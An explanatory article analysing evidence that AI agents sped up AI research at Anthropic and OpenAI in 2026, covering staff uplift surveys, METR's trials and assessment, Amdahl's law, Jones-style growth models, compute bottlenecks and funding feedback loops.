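OpenAI's success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, and these may well include much of the most open-ended research. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust and at recognizing when an approach has reached a dead end.

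### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only what had happened before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

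Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always took Claude's advice would therefore avoid some detours but also abandon many good ideas. To benefit from the advice, researchers have to recognise whether their own move is weak or strong, which takes the same judgment the model is supposed to supply.

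At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote in August 2026. This may understate the agents' influence on planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, and deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Researchers with more agents still have to make such decisions. Lambert imagines a researcher who gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents. A few people would gain more from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents could make up tasks for each other, but Lambert expects similar models to have similar ideas, so that much of the extra work would be repetition.

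### Claude's "lead" and OpenAI's "intern"

In September 2026 both companies published a measure of agents' progress in research as a whole. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that if the trend continues, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of ratings are limited evidence for this forecast. Researchers also presumably handed over the easiest work first, and the remaining work requires more of the judgment that agents lack.

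OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person days. Somebody still has to define the task and direct the work. Even on shorter tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agent's successful attempts.

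It is unclear how much of researchers' time those interventions take. A one-line correction takes seconds, but a researcher may first have to read through hours of an agent's work to find the mistake. On a task that would take the researcher a full day, the agent still saves most of the day if finding the mistake takes an hour, but only about half if it takes four.

When METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, staff said AI sped up the work mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summed up METR's findings in a statement, writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

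### Timing people with and without AI

Researchers use the word *uplift* for how many times more of a given kind of work people get done with AI than without it. The obvious way to measure it is to give people real tasks, let them use AI on a randomly chosen half, and time each task.

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

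That slowdown finding is out of date, because the models and the ways people use them have changed greatly. The developers' misjudgment is still a problem for anyone who relies on surveys. They had just done the work, in projects they knew very well, and they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

METR began a follow-up study with newer tools, but the method stopped working. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some of those who did join held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

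Timing tasks had also become difficult. If a developer runs three agents on three tasks and finishes them all in an hour, each task could be counted as taking an hour or twenty minutes. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

### Why people's own estimates run high

Without a reliable trial, much of the evidence for 2026 comes from asking people, and their answers depend a good deal on the question. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing experienced developers down in METR's trial. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results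 could be right, but the trial is a reason to be suspicious of the survey estimates.

Anthropic's staff reported much higher figures, which rose quickly. In February 2026, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. According to The Indian Express, by October users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

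The October number comes from informal Slack polls and from interviews that METR drew on for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Taken literally, 12 times would mean finishing a year's work in a month. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

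People who answer such a poll have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and few have worked without it in recent months. Todd points out that the heaviest users may also be the most likely to reply. Anthropic's March question sensibly asked about projects that people would have been working on anyway, but the company concedes that many may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. It believes the true gain was somewhat lower than 4 times.

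Outsiders have asked for better surveys. METR reviewed an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it carried out the March poll or what the 4 times referred to. Todd reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimates the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Redwood still regards careful staff surveys as one of the best measures available for models that a company hasn't released.

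The rise from 2 to 12 within a year probably reflects a real improvement, since people are unlikely to have become six times more prone to exaggerate in that time. But the polls used different samples and perhaps different questions, so the size of the rise is no more reliable than the figures themselves.

### From one task to a whole project

Even an exact figure for how much agents speed up one task would overstate how much they speed up a whole project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for everything else. If agents make the coding 10 times faster, it takes half a week. The rest still takes five weeks, so the project takes 5.5 weeks instead of ten, or about 1.8 times faster.

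The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, this is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However large *s* becomes, the other half of the project takes as long as before, so the whole project can't become more than twice as fast.

| Coding becomes | Project speed if coding was 50% of the time | Project speed if coding was 80% of the time |
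|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times faster | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.0 times | 4.8 times |
| instant | 2 times | 5 times |

If coding was half of a ten-week project and agents already do it 10 times faster, speeding up the other half even slightly would help more than speeding up coding further. If agents also cut the other five weeks to four, the project would take 4.5 weeks. That is 2.2 times faster than before, whereas instant coding alone would only make the project twice as fast.

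The other half can also grow, because more code takes more time to review. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If reviewing and sorting this output adds a week to the example, the project takes 6.5 weeks, and the speedup falls from 1.8 times to about 1.5 times.

### When people move to cheaper kinds of work

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When agents make some kinds of work require very little time and effort, people do more of that work.

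In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that nobody would otherwise have started 27% of the tasks Claude helped with, according to Kawasaki, writing for the Japanese site @IT. Many were small improvements that hadn't been worth anyone's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic wouldn't have assigned a person to them for that long, so it gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved work.

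Agents can speed up such tasks enormously and still save researchers little time. Suppose a researcher wants a web page to display her experiments. The page would take 20 hours to build by hand and save her only two hours in total, so she wouldn't build it without an agent. With an agent, she builds it in one hour. That is 20 times faster, but her net saving is only one hour.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies for its researchers. If every project needed a fixed amount of code for each hour of other work, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, they could at most double both the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they merge. Since they merged eight times as much code, they must now be producing more of it for each hour of other work.

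So Kwa used a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. For example, a researcher might run four versions of an experiment instead of spending a day working out which is the most promising. Output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. With eight times the code and a share of one half, each person produces the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

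Kwa's result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved most of their time from coding to other work, so agents would need to have made coding about 23 times faster to produce so many lines. The extra time for other work would make researchers about 2.75 times as productive. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, coding would only need to be about 4 times faster, and they would be about 3 times as productive.

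The estimate is more sensitive to other assumptions. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of the time, a figure that people he asked found reasonable. If it took 30%, the same formula gives only about 1.9 times. He also allows that agents may speed up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that number is very uncertain. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to about 2 times.

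The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa admits that they may not, since writing code with agents is fun, and he has seen colleagues at METR use agents to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. On the other hand, he assumes that AI doesn't help at all with work other than coding, which is surely too pessimistic. He estimates that coding agents alone let each person do about 2.5 times as much research, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times is much lower, and the public data aren't good enough to choose between them.

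Research also needs compute, so neither number measures how much faster the models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, with the gains concentrated in engineering. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his own figures. Greenblatt's rough formula implies that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast if they had the same number of chips for experiments.

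## When the loops speed themselves up: the models

A research team that works 1.8 times as fast will finish its next AI model sooner. The one after that will arrive sooner still only if the new model speeds the team up again, by enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find. Economists have a standard economic model of this problem, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about the values of a few numbers in it.

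### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower in practice, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless the number of researchers doubles too. Everything else that makes researchers productive goes into *k*.

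When people do all the research, steady progress therefore requires an ever-larger staff. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI could change this because better algorithms can supply the labour. Suppose AI does all the research, and a new method halves the compute that each AI researcher needs. The company can then run twice as many of them on the same chips. *L* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, is exponential if *r* is exactly 1 (*A* rises by the same percentage every year), and slows down if *r* is below 1.

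For example, let λ be 1 and let the first doubling of *A* take six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of *A* | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 19.7 |
| All five | 17 months | 30 months | 59 months |

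With *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 21 months. In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of such explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite. Some limit would stop the process first, but the model could still fit well for many doublings before then, enough to matter.

The ratio *r* doesn't depend on *k*. A company that doubles *k*, say by managing its researchers better, halves every doubling time in the table, but in the right-hand column each doubling still takes longer than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest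 model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the number is above 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r*, the ratio of λ to β, from historical data, even though they can't observe λ or β directly. If *A* has grown at a steady rate while research inputs also grew, the extra inputs must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by that of research inputs, both measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if *A*, staff and chips all triple every year, *r* is 1.

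Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs tripled each year, since staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collect vary much more. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others cover the whole development process. Dividing each estimate by the growth in inputs gives a wide range for *r*.

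| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in *A* | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an estimate from 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process, an estimate from 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, an estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. If he is right, *r* is well above 1. But researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures becomes an error in *A*. For models released since 2024, outsiders have only uncertain compute figures. The staff figures are also rough, because they count all of a company's employees, not just its researchers.

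Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the work. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Both papers rely heavily on the same set of earlier estimates, so they don't independently confirm each other. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the second paper complained that half the inputs to one of its key estimates were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

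Ho and Parker Whitfill made a broader criticism in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They found some evidence for an *r* above 1, but thought the data too weak and the models too badly specified to support much confidence. They recommended targeted experiments instead of further analysis of the same historical data. This recommendation seems right because a plausible change in one input moves *r* from 0.8 to 2.1.

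### A burst of progress with *r* below 1

In this model, an *r* below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress could still be very fast for a few years. Automating research can add a great deal of labour at once, so progress can jump to a higher speed before it starts to slow.

Suppose that people double *A* every 12 months. AI then takes over the research and supplies ten times as much labour, with λ = 1 and *r* = 0.7. The first doubling takes 1.2 months, and the next four take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months, so *A* rises 32-fold in the first year instead of doubling. The ninth doubling takes 12.9 months and is the first to take longer than doublings did before automation. By the time it starts, developers have made about eight years of ordinary progress in less than three.

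The size of the burst depends on how much labour arrives and how well it can be used. If λ is 0.5, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. The burst also depends on automation being sudden. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the early GPT-4 period, estimates that automating 90% of the tasks in AI research is loosely like having ten times the staff, and that automating all of them is perhaps like having 100 times. But it predicts that AI will master different tasks at different times, which would spread the gain over years. By 2026 agents had taken over much of the coding but little of the planning, so the prediction about uneven timing seems to have been right.

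### How strong the feedback was in 2026

The examples so far assume that AI does all the research. To deal with partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues split the research loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

- **Return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each percent of growth in research effort. This is the *r* estimated from history.
- **Effect of capability on research:** how much research effort rises when models get more capable.
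- **Effect of efficiency on capability:** how much more capable models get when algorithmic efficiency rises.

The product is the feedback strength. If it is above 1, the loop produces self-sustaining acceleration.

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 15 more ECI points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. When *r* is 1, the feedback strength reaches 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

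Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. To roughly estimate the actual gain, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model when Claude Code came out, which scores 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no productivity gain at the start and made them 4 times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring 2026 poll, each point added about 9%. That gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. The economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

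The result depends on staff uplift and *r*, two numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows the same calculation with the lower uplift estimates by Greenblatt and Kwa, and with an *r* of 2.1, which follows from Ho's figure.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Feedback strength if *r* = 1 | Feedback strength if *r* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt) | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
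| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination is above 1, and it is probably an overestimate. Staff probably overestimated their uplift, and people are only one input to research. Also, the poll was about Mythos Preview, and if that model scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point was smaller.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. The economists note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the early points added almost nothing, the latest ones must have added more than 9% each. If *r* is 1, an uplift of about 12 times over the 16 points would have reached the threshold. Users of Anthropic's best internal model gave that figure in October 2026, but they were describing a later model, which presumably scores higher.

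The paper also gives a way to estimate the middle link without asking staff. A more capable model can replace more copies of a weaker one, and studies imply that an ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running agents gives the gain in research effort per point. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to gain 15% per point. No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting point. The studies behind the 15–30% range are also old and used different tasks.

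In a note for METR, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that labour can't replace

AI labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, known as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping, but if it is above 1, enough labour can make up for the shortage, for instance by planning each experiment more carefully.

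The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed and the two inputs count equally at the start.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | unlimited | unlimited |

The column for σ = 0.5 follows Amdahl's law for a project in which coding takes half of the time.

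Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace compute. In the basic version of their model, labour replaced compute fairly well. In the other version, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the newest models, it hardly replaced compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

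The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a company's growing stock of chips lets them run many more experiments. But if they have to test each idea at close to full size, the number of chips needed for each experiment grows as fast as the stock, and the number of experiments they can run barely changes.

Fixed compute weakens the loop even in the middle column. The historical estimates of *r* come from years when both staff and chips grew rapidly. If only labour grows, and it accounts for half of research effort, an *r* of 1 falls to 0.5. Ho's estimate of 2.1 falls to about 1.05, which is barely enough for acceleration.

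Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues, whose research is the source of the first two rows in the table of *r* estimates, found that methods had improved faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, a new method would help only after training compute had grown enough to use it. If compute then stopped growing, capability would eventually stop improving too, however many good methods the AI researchers found.

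But perhaps developers found methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models. A company with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues raise both possibilities. We can't tell from history which is right, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and developers have never had to work for long without that growth.

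### Too many agents on one problem

Even with plenty of chips, a company may run out of useful ways to divide up its research. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing new if it makes the same discovery as the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to make a change and test it before they know what to change next.

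Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much labour a project can use. The Jones model leaves out this limit. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times the labour always makes progress ten times as fast, and a trillion times the labour makes it a million times as fast. Better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, raise the limit, but somebody has to develop them.

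If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI labour, the outcome depends on *r* as before. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. So an *r* above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out when other inputs are fixed.

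AI agents have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy can start with all the others' knowledge, and copies can share code and experiment logs without months of training. But copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

One experiment gives an idea of how soon the returns can fall. METR researchers had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People who had contributed to NanoGPT estimated that each 1% of extra speed cost around $2,500 in human labour, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results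 come from a single run on a single problem, so they are weak evidence of what a large team of agents could do. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, which would help distinguish the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find.

Nathan Lambert expects so much duplication and friction that he calls the process "lossy self-improvement". In *Interconnects*, he writes that models will become central to AI development but that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Besides the limits of human supervision, he points to company politics. Leaders have to decide which teams get compute worth billions of dollars, and he doubts they will hand it all to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. He also remembers that AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, caused excitement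 while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

AutoML is a weak precedent because its tools searched through options that people had defined, while agents now write and run whole experiments. Lambert himself expects language models to do more than AutoML did. His point about politics is stronger, but leaders who see agents produce good results will be under pressure to give those agents more chips.

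The meaning of "linear" is also unclear here. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. The ECI has the same ambiguity, since every 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute or the equivalent in better algorithms. Steady progress on the ECI therefore requires exponential growth in these inputs. People who expect linear progress on the ECI may be predicting the same thing as people who expect exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency.

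### The time each cycle takes

In the Jones model, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In reality, developers have to train an AI model and deploy it before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the time each loop takes the *generation time* and shows that it limits how explosive growth can be.

If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is finite too, no matter how quickly the gains grow. Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many cycles happen before it, so cycle times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite.

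The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and double the computers' speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doubling time shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

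Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. But his argument only rules out infinite growth. Growth could still be extremely fast with a fixed cycle, so the argument offers little comfort to anyone preparing for dangerous models. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, suppose the pace of research changes only when a new model comes out, every six months. *A* doubles in the first cycle, and has grown 5-fold by the end of the second, 26-fold by the end of the third, and about 930-fold after two years. At a constant pace it would have grown 16-fold in those two years.

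### Adding the funding loop

Most of these limits are less severe if the company can keep buying chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research and the economy together, so that higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Ord's argument is a reason not to take the infinity literally, but the simulation shows how much a little automation in other sectors can add.

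A funding loop on its own is not unusual. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that any company can put its profits into research and earn more as a result, yet no company has taken over the world this way. In its example, a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The feedback is far too weak to sustain itself, because the firm saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to earn its money back.

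For an AI developer, we can estimate the strength of the funding loop by following the money around it once. This takes three assumptions:

1. Revenue rises tenfold for every 15 ECI points, the relation that the forecasting group AI Futures uses.
2. Training compute rises in proportion to revenue.
3. Ten times the training compute adds 15 ECI points, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration.

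A developer that gains 15 points earns ten times the revenue, buys ten times the compute and gains another 15 points. The feedback strength is exactly 1, the critical value.

The second assumption is too generous, at least for Anthropic. Between the first half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue rose about 29-fold, while its compute spending rose about 8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute spending grew 63% as much as revenue. If training compute follows the same pattern, and a dollar buys as much compute as before, the strength of the funding loop falls to 0.63.

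The research loop had a strength of 0.56 with Anthropic's own estimate of uplift. On its own, either loop would fade. One extra point of capability would lead to 0.56 further points through research, those to 0.31, and so on. But the same extra point also brings in money. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the strengths of the loops add up:

| Uplift estimate | Research loop | Funding loop | Together |
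|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Kwa, 2.5 times | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic's poll, 4 times | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.19 |

The full condition also has a term for the experiments that the extra revenue pays for. This term adds about 0.3 if *r* is 1, chips account for half of research effort, and spending on experiments follows revenue in the same way. The total would then be above 1 even with Greenblatt's low estimate.

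That doesn't mean self-sustaining acceleration had begun by late 2026. The first assumption is the weakest. Revenue and ECI scores rose over the same years, but some of the revenue came from better products, more salespeople and greater familiarity with AI, and might have come even if capability had risen less. A developer can also gain revenue by taking customers from a competitor, which doesn't increase the industry's total budget. The effect on the wider economy seems much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

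Each extra dollar may also buy less compute than before, as Anthropic found when it had to pay a premium for short-term capacity. Local opposition makes the shortage worse. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The sum of the loops' strengths also leaves out how long each loop takes. Researchers can start using a new agent within days, but a pass through the funding loop takes around two years on ordinary contracts. Two loops whose strengths add up to just above 1 could therefore take years to produce a visible acceleration, and one of them could weaken in the meantime.

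The funding loop will eventually weaken, because revenue can't keep growing tenfold. Under the first assumption, another 30 ECI points would raise Anthropic's revenue from $67.8 billion a year to $6.8 trillion, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. Well before revenue reached that level, further acceleration would have to come mostly from the research loop.

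## How much faster AI is improving: the measurements to late 2026

If agents are speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. For most of 2026, outsiders could look for this only in released models. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

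Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, the team reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. A substantial acceleration would therefore probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

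METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study whether the company's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any change was due to AI. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much more efficient its algorithms had become, its spending on running agents, and its internal surveys. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones.

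Two Anthropic researchers met the team often and did part of the analysis. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than these two about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their involvement made the work better informed but somewhat less independent. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

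In May 2026, METR (2026) told Anthropic that its February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One complaint was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research. By October, METR believed this was happening.

### From benchmark scores to an acceleration factor

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If you plot each model's score against its date, you can draw one line through the models from before October 2025 and another through the later ones. The acceleration factor is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

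The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent slope at 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. Anthropic gained roughly as much between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous two years.

If 15 AECI points correspond to ten times the training compute, as 15 ECI points do, Anthropic's yearly progress went from the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute to about an 85-fold one. The factor of 1.9 doesn't mean the models became 1.9 times as capable.

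Two straight lines with different slopes describe a single change of speed, not progress that keeps getting faster. The slope may still be rising, but a year of models is too little data to tell.

The 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8, or from about 23 to 42 points a year if the earlier slope was 15. That interval covers only the error in fitting the lines. Separately, after reviewing all the evidence, including some it couldn't publish, METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's summary calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR offered it as a judgement. Team members disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

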